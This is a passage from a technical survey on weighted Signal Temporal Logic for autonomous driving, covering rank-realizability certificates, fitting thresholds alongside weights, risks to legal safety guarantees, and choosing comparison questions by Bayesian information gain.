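The running example meets these conditions for A and B at weights (1, 1), where A's score of 1 comes from the speed term and B's score of 1 comes from the distance term. Raising the speed weight to 1.1 puts A first, and raising the distance weight to 1.1 instead puts B first. The certificate can cover at most as many trajectories as the formula has terms, because each trajectory needs its own term.

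Karagulle and colleagues search for such a valuation with a MILP. For each trajectory, every part of the formula has two binary variables. When switched on, one requires the score to be at most 1 and the other requires it to be at least 1. Both are on at the top of the formula, which fixes the total score at 1. For an "and", the program requires every operand to be at least 1 and exactly one of them to be at most 1, so that operand equals 1 and the path continues through it. For an "or", the two requirements are swapped. A predicate with both variables on is the deciding term, and another constraint prevents it from deciding a second trajectory. All other terms must differ from 1 by at least a margin ε, which the program maximizes. As in weight fitting, pruning and logarithms make the constraints linear. If the largest ε is positive, the solver has found a valuation that meets the conditions.

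If the solver finds no point with equal scores and distinct deciding terms, the formula may still be able to produce every ranking, because the weights for different rankings may lie in separate regions that never meet at such a point. Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge this and describe efficiently testing whether a formula cannot produce every ranking as an open problem. Testing small subsets can sometimes prove that it cannot. A formula that can produce every ranking of twelve trajectories can also produce every ranking of any two or three of them. Testing every ranking of all 66 pairs and 220 triples takes 1,452 small fits, and if any one of those rankings is proven impossible, the full set is not rank-realizable.

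### When terms share weights

A positive result can also be wrong, because the four conditions are not always sufficient. Take "always (x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0)" over two steps, with time weights u₀ and u₁ and weights w₁ and w₂ on the "and". The base weights are

b₁ = u₀w₁, b₂ = u₀w₂, b₃ = u₁w₁, b₄ = u₁w₂,

so b₁b₄ always equals b₂b₃. Suppose four trajectories have margins (1, 10, 10, 10), (10, 1, 10, 10), (10, 10, 1, 10) and (10, 10, 10, 1) on these terms. With all weights at 1, each trajectory scores 1 through its own term, and all four conditions hold. Near this valuation the four scores equal the four base weights, so the product of scores 1 and 4 equals the product of scores 2 and 3. Trajectories 1 and 4 can therefore never both rank above 2 and 3. The best and the worst trajectory must be 1 and 4 or 2 and 3, in either order, which leaves only 8 of the 24 rankings. Larger changes to the weights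 can create ties but no new rankings.

Karagulle and colleagues' proof assumes that each deciding term's base weight can change independently. Their fourth condition ensures that the starting valuation exists, but not that the base weights can change independently around it. An extra check would repair the certificate. It gives each deciding term a row with a 1 for every weight on the term's path and a 0 for every other weight, and it passes if the rows are linearly independent. Small changes to the weights can then move all the scores independently. In the example, the first and last rows have the same sum as the middle two, so the check fails. It always passes for φ, where each margin has its own time weight.

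Reward functions in reinforcement learning have a similar limit. A Markov reward depends only on the current step, and a trajectory's score is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that no such reward can express certain orderings of trajectories. For example, suppose an agent in an unchanging state chooses between two actions twice, and a person prefers trajectories that repeat the same action. The scores of the two repeating trajectories add up to the same total as those of the two mixed ones, so the repeating trajectories cannot both score higher than both mixed ones. Abel and colleagues provide polynomial-time algorithms that either find a suitable reward or show that none exists. Their problem is easier than fitting weighted STL because a sum is linear in the unknown rewards, whereas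 weighted STL has nested minima and maxima.

### The robot test and the equivalent formulas

Karagulle and colleagues applied the certificate to a simulated robot that has to visit one of two regions within ten seconds and reach a third in the next ten, while avoiding a square obstacle and staying inside a boundary. They generated twelve trajectories that satisfied the task, each with random weights. The solver found no valuation that met the conditions. They were not surprised, because several trajectories were very similar and therefore hard to put in every possible order. But similarity alone does not make a ranking impossible. Under φ, when the time weights are free, two lawful drives can be ranked in either order if each has a larger margin than the other somewhere, however small the differences are, although the weights may have to be extreme.

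They then treated the trajectories as unknowns and searched for a set that the formula could rank in every order. This gave a capacity of at least 45, the largest number for which the solver returned an answer within an hour. The search didn't require the trajectories to obey the robot's equations of motion, so the result doesn't imply that the formula can rank 45, or even twelve, real trajectories in every order.

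The search for unknown trajectories must also handle predicates that depend on the same measurement. For a region between x = 7 and x = 9, the margins x − 7 and 9 − x always add up to 2, so the solver cannot choose them separately. Karagulle and colleagues replace log(x − 7) with log x − log 7, and require running the original certificate again on the trajectories found this way. The second run does not remove the problem of shared weights. The robot formula uses the same weights for the sides of a region at every time step, so the figure of 45 is not proven until the rows pass the extra check.

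Their last experiment compares formulas that accept the same trajectories. The simplest starts from χ = "x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0" at a single time step:

| Formula | Lower bound on capacity |
|---|---|
| χ | 2 |
| χ or χ | 2 |
| χ and χ | 4 |
| (χ or χ) and (χ or χ) | 4 |
| four copies of χ joined by "and" | 8 |
| two copies of "(χ or χ) and (χ or χ)" joined by "or" | 6 |

Each predicate here has a weight of its own, so the certificate problem does not arise. The table confirms that the number of weights is a poor guide to capacity. The last formula contains eight copies of χ, but its bound is smaller than that of the formula with four. The true difference is uncertain because each entry is only the bound the solver could establish within an hour.

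They also tested ψ = "always χ" over windows of increasing length T. For T = 1, 2 and 3, the bounds were 2, 4 and 6 for ψ, twice as high for both "ψ or ψ" and "ψ and ψ", and four times as high for two formulas with four copies. The exact doubling is weak evidence about how capacity grows, because these formulas share weights between time steps and the values for T = 1 don't fit the other table. If that window has one step, ψ is the same as χ, and "ψ or ψ" should have a capacity of 2 instead of 4. If it has two steps, as the paper's notation indicates, ψ can produce all six rankings of three trajectories with suitable deciding terms, so its bound should be at least 3.

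### What extra capacity costs

A formula that can produce every ranking cannot predict much from a few answers. Under φ, if trajectory 1 is better than trajectory 2, then w₂/w₁ must be above 16, which determines the other five comparisons among the four trajectories. Under "φ or φ", the same answer leaves 12 rankings possible and determines none of the other comparisons.

High agreement on the training pairs also becomes less informative. A formula that is rank-realizable over the trajectories in the data can match any set of answers without cycles, so full agreement is no evidence that it describes the person's taste. Under φ, a random ranking of the four trajectories has only a 25% chance of a perfect fit. An engineer can test for this flexibility by ranking the training trajectories at random, deriving answers from that ranking and refitting the weights. If agreement is almost as high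 as on the real answers, the formula is too flexible for the amount of data. In their 2024 paper on choosing questions, Karagulle and colleagues likewise avoid automatically selecting the valuation with the highest agreement, because it may overfit.

Repetition also makes the weights harder to read. In the "φ or φ" fit for the passenger who prefers B to A and F to E, speed has a lower weight than distance in one copy and a higher weight in the other, so neither copy alone describes the passenger. B and E get their scores from speed in the first copy, and A and F get theirs from distance in the second, so a drive scores well if it is either very slow or very far from the pedestrian. An engineer could write this preference more briefly as "distance ≥ 2 or speed ≤ 10", but that formula would accept drives that break one of the two rules, while "φ or φ" still requires both.

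The second copy also makes the fitting problem larger. For a lawful drive of 50 steps, the standard encoding needs 206 binary variables for "φ or φ" instead of 102 for φ. So before adding a copy, it is worth asking the clashing questions again and checking whether a missing measurement, such as braking, explains the answers. A braking clause would add a weight with a clear meaning, and the fitted formula could apply it to drives the passenger has never compared.

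## Fitting thresholds together with weights

When no weights match a passenger's answers, an engineer might also fit the thresholds. The speed limit in φ is 10 m/s, but the passenger may judge speed against a different limit. The preference papers by Karagulle and colleagues fit only the weights and keep the engineer's thresholds fixed. No published method appears to fit the thresholds of a formula to pairwise comparisons, with or without weights. The closest work that uses comparisons, *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), learns temporal goals and their order from sequences of discrete events, which have no numerical thresholds.

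Thresholds are often unknown when the data are not pairwise preferences. *Video2STL* (2026) credits Asarin and colleagues (2011) with parametric STL, in which the constants in predicates and the ends of time windows can be parameters. The usual task is to find parameter values for which a set of expert trajectories satisfies the formula.

### A higher limit or a larger weight

With all weights at 1, moving the speed limit L changes the scores of A and B as follows:

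| Speed limit L | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | −0.5 | 1 | B |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | A |

Changing a weight has the same effect. With the limit at 10 and a speed weight of 2, A scores 2 and B scores 1, as they do with a limit of 11. A speed weight of 0.5 gives the same scores as a limit of 9.5. So the answer "A is better than B" could mean that this passenger tolerates higher speeds, or that closeness matters more to them.

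A second answer doesn't necessarily help. A beats B when w₂(L − 9) is larger than w₁, and E beats F when w₂(L − 9) is smaller than 1.5·w₁. Both conditions contain the same product, because A and F both have a top speed of 9 m/s. For every limit above 9 there are therefore weights that match both answers:

| Speed limit L | Ratios w₂/w₁ that match both answers |
|---|---|
| 9.5 | 2 to 3 |
| 10 | 1 to 1.5 |
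| 11 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.33 to 0.5 |

The engineer needs a fast drive with a different top speed to separate the two explanations. Suppose G reaches 8 m/s and stays 10 m away, while H reaches 3 m/s but comes within 4.2 m. With a limit of 10 and a ratio of 1.25, G scores 2.5 and H scores 2.2. With a limit of 11 and a ratio of 0.625, G scores about 1.9 and H still scores 2.2, so the passenger's choice between G and H rules out one of the two fits.

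Free thresholds also don't resolve the conflict in the previous section, where the passenger preferred B to A and F to E. While the time weights are equal, F can beat E only when w₂(L − 9) is larger than w₁(3.5 − D), where D is the minimum distance. In that case A always beats B, whatever the two thresholds are.

### What comparisons cannot determine

Some thresholds have no effect on any comparison. Take the single clause "always (speed ≤ L)" with the same weight u at every step. A drive with top speed q scores u(L − q), so for two drives

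u(L − q⁺) > u(L − q⁻) exactly when q⁺ < q⁻.

The limit cancels out, so a passenger's answers about such drives would fit a limit of 5 as well as a limit of 50, even after a thousand questions.

L no longer cancels when the time weights are unequal. Suppose the clause covers two steps with weights 1 and 2, and two drives have speeds of 4 then 8 and 7 then 5. With L = 10, the drives score 4 and 3. With L = 8.5, they score 1 and 1.5, so their order changes. But the information about L then depends entirely on the time weights, which the engineer is estimating from the same answers.

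In a formula with several clauses, the thresholds can cancel jointly. With equal time weights, a drive with minimum distance p and top speed q scores

min(w₁(p − D), w₂(L − q)).

Lowering D by δ/w₁ and raising L by δ/w₂ adds δ to both terms, and so to the score of every drive. The ranking stays the same, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the new rules from the old ones. For example, with both weights at 1, changing the rules from 2 m and 10 m/s to 0.5 m and 11.5 m/s adds 1.5 to every score. A and B rise from 1 to 2.5. C, which passes 1 m from the pedestrian, rises from −1 to 0.5 and now counts as safe.

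Fixing one of the thresholds removes this ambiguity. Suppose D is fixed at 2 m, and the passenger finds a top speed of 9 m/s as bad as a minimum distance of 3.25 m, and 8 m/s as bad as 4.5 m. Each extra metre per second is then as bad as losing 1.25 m of distance, so the fitted speed limit is 10 m/s, which is as bad as a distance of 2 m. This limit is an extrapolation, since none of the drives used to fit it reached either limit. If the passenger had matched 8 m/s with 3.875 m instead of 4.5 m, the fitted limit would have been 11 m/s, so an error of about 60 cm in one judgement moves the limit by 1 m/s.

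### How the safety guarantee fails

Soundness holds for any fixed thresholds, so a fitted formula is still sound with respect to its fitted thresholds. But the engineer needs a guarantee about the original thresholds, and moving a threshold in either direction can invalidate that guarantee.

The obvious danger of fitting thresholds is that the program can loosen them. Suppose a passenger prefers C to A. With the original thresholds, no weights can produce this order, so the pair stays misordered and does no harm. If the minimum distance is fitted too, the program can lower it to 0.5 m. With weights (1, 0.3), C then scores 0.5 and A scores 0.3, which increases agreement with the passenger's answers. Moving the thresholds most improves agreement with the answers that the original formula was meant to overrule.

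Tightening a threshold can also put C above A. With a speed limit of 8.5, both drives violate the formula, and with weights (1, 3) A scores −1.5 and C scores −1. C, which passes 1 m from a pedestrian, now ranks above A, which kept both original rules. Any drive with a positive score under a tightened formula still satisfies the original rules, so a controller that accepts only positive scores won't accept a drive that breaks them, though it will reject some lawful drives. If the formula is loosened instead, the controller can accept drives that break the original rules.

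### Sampling and gradients with free thresholds

Random sampling needs only one more random number per threshold, but the engineer has to choose the range, because the theorem that confines the search for weights to values between 0 and 1 does not cover thresholds. If the program draws both weights of the "and" uniformly between 0 and 1 and the speed limit uniformly between 8 and 12, a draw orders both pairs of the example correctly about 9% of the time, compared with 17% when the limit is fixed at 10. In a quarter of the draws the limit is below 9, so A and F become violations.

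The derivative of a score with respect to a threshold is the base weight of the term that determines the score, positive for an upper limit and negative for a lower one. If another predicate determines the score, the derivative is zero. At weights (1, 0.5), A scores 0.5·(L − 9) from its speed and B scores 1 from its distance. A's score minus B's has a derivative of 0.5 with respect to L and 1 with respect to w₂, so a gradient descent step on the answer "A is better" raises both.

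A threshold gets a gradient from more pairs than a time weight does, because the same L applies at all 50 time steps. L gets a gradient whenever speed determines either score (unless the two effects cancel), while a time weight gets one only when its own step determines a score. The learning rate also matters, because at the 10⁻⁵ used in the stop-sign experiment, Adam would need about 100,000 updates to move L by 1 m/s. A's score passes smoothly through zero as L falls below 9, so the loss does not change abruptly when A goes from lawful to unlawful.

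### Why the integer program no longer works as written

The mixed-integer program by Karagulle and colleagues requires every margin to be known, because it takes the margins' logarithms beforehand and solves only for the logarithms of the weights. If L is also unknown, A's speed term becomes v₂ + log(L − 9), which is not linear in L. Each step of each drive has its own such term.

Pruning fails too, because it depends on signs that aren't fixed until the program has chosen the limit L. At L = 10, A satisfies φ and the program keeps all of A's terms. At L = 8.5, A violates φ and the program has to delete the whole distance branch.

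The simplest way to avoid both problems is an outer search over thresholds. The engineer lists candidate thresholds, and for each one the program computes the margins, prunes the branches, takes the logarithms and fits the weights as before. The engineer then keeps the candidate with the highest agreement, ideally measured on pairs not used in the fit. In the running example, 9.5, 10, 11 and 12 all give full agreement. A sensible rule for such ties is to keep the value closest to the original, so the threshold stays at 10.

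Computing time grows quickly with the number of thresholds. The Formula 1 formula has five main limits, all set by hand. Trying five values for each would take 3,125 fits, or about 17 months at four hours per fit. Using random sampling as the inner method would be much faster but would give a worse fit for each candidate.

An engineer could also alternate between fitting the thresholds and fitting the weights. With the weights held fixed, w₂(L − speed) is linear in L, so the program can fit the thresholds exactly using the standard encoding of minima and maxima, without logarithms or pruning. It would then fix those thresholds and refit the weights. Each round never lowers the agreement, but the process can stop at a point where changing the weights and thresholds together would do better.

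Thresholds and weights can be fitted together for simple templates. If each predicate has one weight for all time steps, then w₂(L − q) = k − w₂q, where k = w₂L. This is linear in the two unknowns k and w₂, and the limit L is recovered as k/w₂. Keeping L between 9.5 and 11 adds two linear constraints, 9.5·w₂ ≤ k and k ≤ 11·w₂. If the weights can vary by time step, each step has its own k, and requiring every step to have the same limit reintroduces products of unknowns.

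### The approximate logarithm

Karagulle and colleagues (2026) searched for unknown trajectories with known thresholds. For a predicate s ≥ c, they replaced log(s − c) with log s − log c. It seems the same replacement could also give a linear expression when the threshold L is unknown, because v₂ + log L − log speed is linear in both v₂ and log L.

But with this approximation, v₂ and log L appear only as a sum, so the weight and the threshold, which were partly confounded before, are now completely confounded. An opposite change in the weight can cancel any change in the threshold L, so the threshold adds no rankings that the weights could not already produce.

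It also changes comparisons, because it replaces margins with ratios. At equal weights, A and B tie under ordinary robustness. With ratios, A has 4/2 for distance and 10/9 for speed, while B has 3/2 and 10/6. A's smaller ratio is 1.11 and B's is 1.5, so B wins. Karagulle and colleagues say that the replacement preserves whether a predicate holds but not the exact zero level of the robustness. Negative thresholds have no logarithm, so they add the same constant to the thresholds and the signals. Adding the constant leaves every exact margin unchanged but changes the ratios.

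### Thresholds learned from labels

Unlike a comparison, a class label specifies which side of zero a score should be on, so it directly constrains the threshold. If A and B are labelled acceptable and a drive at 12 m/s is labelled unacceptable for its speed, the limit must lie between 9 and 12 m/s.

The weighted STL network by Yan and Julius uses data of this kind. Its loss is a sum of terms exp(−ζ·l·r), where l is a label of 1 or −1, r is the score and ζ is a tuning constant. Backpropagation jointly fits the time weights, the threshold and the coefficients that combine the measurements into a predicate. In the office test, each example was a 16-minute record of temperature, humidity, light and carbon dioxide, and the formula template had a single "always" operator. After training on 744 examples, the network correctly classified 185 of the 186 test examples (99.46%). Logistic regression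 and three other standard methods classified all 186 correctly, so the advantage of the formula is that people can read it.

The learned predicate requires a weighted sum of five measurements to be at most −0.9854. Light has a coefficient of −0.0075, and the other terms are negligible if the measurements are in their usual units, so the rule is roughly that the light level stays above 131. Multiplying −0.9854 and all the coefficients by the same constant greater than 1 gives the same rule with larger margins, just as a weight does, so −0.9854 has no meaning by itself.

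*STONE*, by Yan, Julius and colleagues, also uses a weighted STL network to classify time series. *Weighted Graph-Based Signal Temporal Logic Inference Using Neural Networks* (2021) likewise leaves both the importance weights and the variables inside the predicates free. These networks show that software can fit both kinds of parameter together, but they are no evidence that preference pairs would determine the parameters' values.

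### Thresholds learned from driving data

Demonstrations provide weaker information than labels because every example is acceptable. *ILCL* (2025) replaces the constant in each predicate with a learnable threshold and fits it to demonstrations. *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) reports the most detailed results for driving. Its rules score the trajectories that a car's planner proposes. It uses human driving from the NuPlan dataset to learn the thresholds of 83 hand-designed predicates and how to combine them. It does not fit importance weights, and its data contain no comparisons.

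If the only aim is to give demonstrations high scores, the best formula is one that accepts everything. Xiong and colleagues therefore tighten every threshold by a small amount α at each training step and shift the logic from "or" towards "and". They tested this in ten runs on scenes where the car follows another vehicle. All the learned rules were trivial with α = 0, 40% were with α = 10⁻⁶, and none were with α = 10⁻⁵.

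They compared the learned comfort limits on acceleration with values from an earlier user study:

| Direction | User study | Learned, mean and standard deviation of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1.23 | 1.1 ± 0.21 |
| Backward | 1.13 | 1.045 ± 0.12 |
| Left | 0.98 | 0.9 ± 0.11 |
| Right | 0.98 | 0.95 ± 0.51 |

The average learned thresholds are 3 to 11% below those from the user study, which is encouraging because these thresholds are hard to guess. But the tightening rate presumably affects the final thresholds, and the published results for different rates cover only training time and trivial rules. The spread for right turns is also more than half the mean. Xiong and colleagues attribute the spread to differences between driving environments, such as Boston's narrow streets and the boulevards of Las Vegas. Because the spread is between repeated runs, it also suggests that the same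 method can produce quite different thresholds.

In closed-loop simulation across all scenarios, the learned rules scored 0.92 when other cars replayed recorded paths and 0.93 when they reacted. Expert rules scored 0.90 and 0.91. This comparison tests the logic and the thresholds together, so it doesn't show how much the thresholds contributed. People often want to be driven differently from how they drive, so thresholds learned from drivers may not suit passengers.

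One driving study collected people's preferences, but only after setting the parameters. Karlsson and colleagues (2021) calibrated the parameters of a penalty to produce aggressive, neutral and defensive driving, according to a summary by co-author van Waveren (*Paper Accepted ICRA 2021*). They found that people preferred different styles, and that these preferences correlated with how people described their own driving. In the summary, van Waveren does not mention using comparisons to set the parameters.

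### Fixing the legal thresholds

The natural safeguard is to hold every legal or safety threshold fixed and fit only the comfort thresholds. For φ, this means keeping the limits of 2 m and 10 m/s and adding a clause "always (speed ≤ θ)", where θ is the passenger's own limit. Holding the thresholds fixed also prevents the joint shift that made C safe.

This is not quite enough if "and" joins the comfort clause to the rules. With θ = 8.5, A breaks the comfort limit by 0.5. If the comfort weight is 3 and all other weights are 1, A scores −1.5, below C, which scores −1 despite breaking the legal distance rule. Karagulle and colleagues avoided most such cases by setting their comfort limit on acceleration at 10, which any reasonable drive satisfies. FLoRA learned a limit of 1.1 for forward acceleration. If the units are the same, a fitted limit near that value would count many brisk but lawful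 starts as violations.

Checking the legal rules separately solves this. The program first evaluates the original formula with its fixed thresholds and ranks every lawful drive above every unlawful one. It uses the fitted score only to order drives within each group. Drive A then ranks above drive C for any values of θ and the weights. A planner can likewise maximize the fitted score over only the trajectories that satisfy the legal formula.

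In *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Cho and Oh deliberately let legal limits move, since a car may have to cross a double yellow line to get past an obstacle. They learn a required margin for each rule from expert demonstrations. For a simple rule, this is the same as shifting its threshold, so a margin of −0.5 on "always (distance ≥ 2)" would permit a distance of 1.5 m. At each moment of a demonstration, they record the lowest robustness over the coming seconds, and they fit a regression to predict this value from features of the situation, such as the distances to other cars.

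Cho and Oh limit the risk in two ways. The user sets bounds on the margin, and the margin returns to zero when the situation is too unlike the demonstrations, which restores the original rule. An engineer fitting thresholds to comparisons could adopt both measures, using a range of zero width for any rule that passengers' preferences should not affect.

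## Choosing comparison questions and updating beliefs about the weights

One well-chosen question can be more informative than many others. In the previous section, the passenger's choice between drives G and H distinguished between two explanations that both fit the earlier answers. Choosing questions well also matters because people get tired of comparing drives. Participants in the first driving study compared fifty pairs per scenario, and Karagulle and colleagues write that even fifty could be overwhelming. In their 2024 paper on choosing questions, they use each person's answers so far to pick the next pair and ask at most twelve questions per scenario.

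Their procedure works like this:

1. Draw a finite set of weight valuations uniformly at random and give each the same probability.
2. Calculate the weighted robustness of every trajectory under every valuation.
3. Show the passenger the pair whose answer should reveal most about which valuation is right.
4. Update the probabilities of the valuations using Bayes' rule.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until one valuation has a probability of 99%, the question limit is reached or no pairs are left. Return the most probable valuation.

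The program evaluates the temporal logic formula only in step 2, before the interview. With 17 trajectories and 1,000 weight valuations, it stores 17,000 scores and looks them up during the interview, so a complicated formula doesn't keep the passenger waiting.

### From an answer to a probability

People sometimes give an answer that their own preferences would not predict, especially if two drives are almost equally good. Karagulle and colleagues represent this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, and use weighted robustness as the measure of quality. If the passenger's valuation is w, the chance that they choose A over B is

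P(A | w) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r is the weighted robustness under w. Only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of 0 gives a chance of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 4 gives 98%.

Suppose the sample contains only two valuations of the running example, (1, 2) and (1, 0.5), and each starts with a probability of 0.5:

| Valuation | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of choosing A | Probability after "A" | Probability after "B" |
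|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.659 | 0.302 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.378 | 0.341 | 0.698 |

Bayes' rule multiplies each valuation's probability by the probability of the actual answer under that valuation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. After the answer "A", the first valuation has a probability of 0.731/(0.731 + 0.378) = 0.659. The second valuation becomes less likely, but later answers can raise its probability again.

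*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method that learns temporal logic formulas from a teacher's labels on individual sequences of events. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that contradicts it. This can quickly narrow down millions of candidates, but if a passenger's answers were treated this way, one careless answer could permanently eliminate the right weights.

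In the Bradley–Terry model, the overall size of the weights also affects the choice probabilities, although it doesn't affect the ranking. The difference between A and B is twice as large under (2, 4) as under (1, 2), so the probability of choosing A is 0.881 instead of 0.731. Consistent answers from a passenger would therefore make (2, 4) look more likely than (1, 2). Karagulle and colleagues rescale the weights to control this bias towards large weights, as described below.

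### Choosing the next pair

The program measures uncertainty about the weights as entropy, which is 1 bit for two equally likely valuations. In the example, the entropy would fall to 0.925 bits after the answer "A" and to 0.883 bits after "B". The predicted probabilities of these answers are 0.554 and 0.446, so the expected entropy is 0.907 bits and the expected information gain is 0.093 bits. The program calculates this gain for every remaining pair and presents the pair with the largest gain for comparison.

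For the four drives in the running example, the gains before the first question are:

| Pair | Chance of choosing the first drive under (1, 2) | Chance under (1, 0.5) | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.731 | 0.378 | 0.093 |
| E and F | 0.378 | 0.731 | 0.093 |
| A and E | 0.622 | 0.269 | 0.093 |
| F and B | 0.731 | 0.378 | 0.093 |
| A and F | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| E and B | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0 |

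The last two pairs would not help distinguish the two valuations. A and F tie under both, so the passenger would be equally likely to choose either. E has larger margins than B on both distance and speed, so it has the same advantage under both valuations.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) explains why information gain tends to select questions that people can answer. The gain is the program's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the person's weights were known. This is 0.991 − 0.898 = 0.093 for A and B, and 1 − 1 = 0 for A and F. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but the program can't predict.

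An older criterion, volume removal, scores a question only by how unpredictable its answer is, so it would rank the pointless comparison of A and F above the comparison of A and B. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing someone two identical trajectories is an optimal question under this criterion. In their example, a robot needs to learn how fast to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 m/s. Under volume removal, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s, which nobody can tell apart.

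*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also selects questions by information gain, but lets each feature's influence vary from one question to the next. An influence of zero represents a person who paid no attention to that feature when answering. A similar change could help with driving videos, because a passenger watching the pedestrian may not notice a difference in jerk.

### The noise parameter

Karagulle and colleagues control the scale of the weights with a parameter u between 0 and 0.5. For every pair and every valuation in the sample, the less likely answer must have a probability of at most u. In the Bradley–Terry model, this means that the two scores must differ by at least log((1 − u)/u), which is 0.575 for u = 0.36, the value in the simulator study. The program reaches this minimum by multiplying the outermost weights by a constant.

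Apart from the tie between A and F, the smallest difference in the table above comes from a score gap of 0.5, so multiplying both valuations by 1.15 is enough. Multiplication can't separate A and F, so the engineer has to leave out exact ties.

The scale of the valuations strongly affects how fast their probabilities change. Suppose a passenger with weights (1, 2) always chooses the drive with the higher score. At the original scale, the probability of (1, 2) is only 95% after all four informative questions. If both valuations were four times larger, the probability would pass 99% after two questions, A against B and E against F.

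The value u = 0.36 is the highest error rate the model allows on any pair. Most pairs will have a much lower one, so the model does not assume that people make mistakes 36% of the time. For example, if a valuation's closest pair differs by 0.01, its weights have to grow by a factor of about 58. A difference of 0.2 on another pair then becomes 11.5, and the model gives the less likely answer a probability of about 1 in 100,000. A single such answer would practically rule out the valuation.

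### The agreement bound

The most probable valuation isn't always the one that matches the most answers, because a valuation also gains probability by being confident about the answers it gets right. Karagulle and colleagues limit how far the two can differ. They state that on the questions already asked, the most probable valuation agrees with the best-matching one in at least this share of cases:

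1 − log(1 − u) / log(u).

In the proof's worst case, the best-matching valuation predicts all L answers correctly but gives each one the lowest probability a correct prediction can have, 1 − u. The whole set of answers then has probability (1 − u)ᴸ. Another valuation that gets N answers wrong gives each of those a probability of at most u and each of the others at most 1, so the whole set has probability at most uᴺ. It can be more probable than the best-matching valuation only if uᴺ ≥ (1 − u)ᴸ, which means it gets at most a fraction log(1 − u)/log(u) of the answers wrong.

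| u | Minimum score difference | Guaranteed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 99.8% |
| 0.10 | 2.20 | 95% |
| 0.32 | 0.75 | 66% |
| 0.36 | 0.58 | 56% |
| 0.46 | 0.16 | 21% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0% |

At u = 0.36, the guarantee is only about 56%, so after twelve questions the returned valuation could get up to five answers wrong. The bound covers only the questions the passenger has already answered, so it doesn't limit errors on new pairs.

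Another problem is that the proof assumes one valuation in the sample matches every answer, a condition the theorem doesn't state. Without it, the bound can fail. Suppose u = 0.36 and there are ten answers. One valuation predicts nine correctly, giving each a probability of 0.64, but gives the tenth a probability of only 0.001. A second valuation gets all ten wrong, giving each actual answer a probability of 0.36. The second is about twice as probable as the first, since 0.36¹⁰ is about 0.000037 and 0.64⁹ × 0.001 is about 0.000018. The program would therefore return the second, which agrees with the first on only one question in ten. This is an extreme case, but people do give inconsistent answers, so assuming a perfect match is unrealistic.

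### Why the guarantees for greedy questioning lapse

The program picks the best next question without planning the ones after it, because finding the best complete plan is generally too hard. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) describes a known bound for this greedy method. If answers contain no errors, the method needs on average at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best possible plan, where p is the smallest starting probability of any candidate. For 1,000 equally likely valuations, that factor is 7.9, so the guarantee is loose even when answers are error-free.

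The proof relies on adaptive submodularity, which means that the expected benefit of a question never grows as more answers come in. If answers contain no errors, one measure of the benefit is how much of the starting probability a question is expected to eliminate. This amount never grows, because an eliminated valuation never returns. For questions with two possible answers, this measure selects the same questions as information gain.

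When answers are noisy, the expected information gain from a question can rise after another question is answered. Suppose the program gives (1, 2) a probability of 0.9, so that asking about E and F has an expected gain of 0.033 bits. If the passenger first unexpectedly prefers B to A, the probability of (1, 2) falls to 0.80, and the expected gain from asking about E and F rises to 0.060 bits. A greedy method couldn't have planned for this increase.

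Golovin and colleagues also show that noisy answers can make greedy methods ask far more questions than necessary. They represent each noisy candidate as a group of error-free copies, one for each pattern of mistakes, so the aim becomes finding the right group. A greedy method that only tries to eliminate copies may waste questions on telling apart members of the same group. In one of their examples with n candidates, a single question would identify the right group, but this method takes n/2 on average. Choosing the questions that give the most information about the groups doesn't fully solve the problem, since in other cases they construct, that method needs about n/log(n) times as many questions as the optimal strategy.

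Bıyık and colleagues claimed a guarantee for greedy information gain with noisy answers. Their proof uses ordinary submodularity, which applies to a list of questions fixed in advance, but the program chooses each question based on the answers so far. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) notes that the common criteria for choosing questions in this field are not adaptively submodular. Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer applies, citing Golovin and colleagues and Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022).

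A weaker guarantee covers the case where the program may repeat questions. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that greedy questioning is near-optimal if the answers separate the candidates well enough, and gives examples where it fails if they don't. This separation is the difference between the answer probabilities under different valuations. For the question comparing E and B, it is zero, since both valuations give E a 62% chance of being preferred.

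The program can also waste questions distinguishing between valuations that rank every drive in the same order but give different answer probabilities. It keeps asking until one valuation reaches 99% probability, although the choice between them doesn't affect the ranking. An engineer could avoid this by adding up the probabilities of all valuations that produce the same ranking and stopping when one ranking reaches 99%. The 2024 paper on generalized acquisition functions takes a similar approach, letting the designer specify which differences between candidates matter for the application.

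### When to stop

A fixed confidence threshold doesn't account for the passenger's effort. Bıyık and colleagues instead assign each question a penalty, for example based on the time it takes to answer, and stop when no remaining question has an expected gain greater than its penalty. If each comparison in the running example had a penalty of 0.1 bits, the program wouldn't ask any, because the best gain is 0.093 bits. It is difficult to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth.

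Karagulle and colleagues' pseudocode also contains a slip. As written, it continues while confidence is below 99%, the question limit allows another question, or any pairs are left, so it can keep asking questions after reaching 99% confidence. The conditions should be joined by "and", as the paper's text implies.

### Tests with simulated passengers

Karagulle and colleagues first tested the method on simulated passengers, each with a known valuation. The two scenarios were a car approaching a pedestrian crossing and a car overtaking on a motorway. Each had 17 lawful trajectories, and therefore 136 possible pairs. The formulas included the comfort clauses described earlier.

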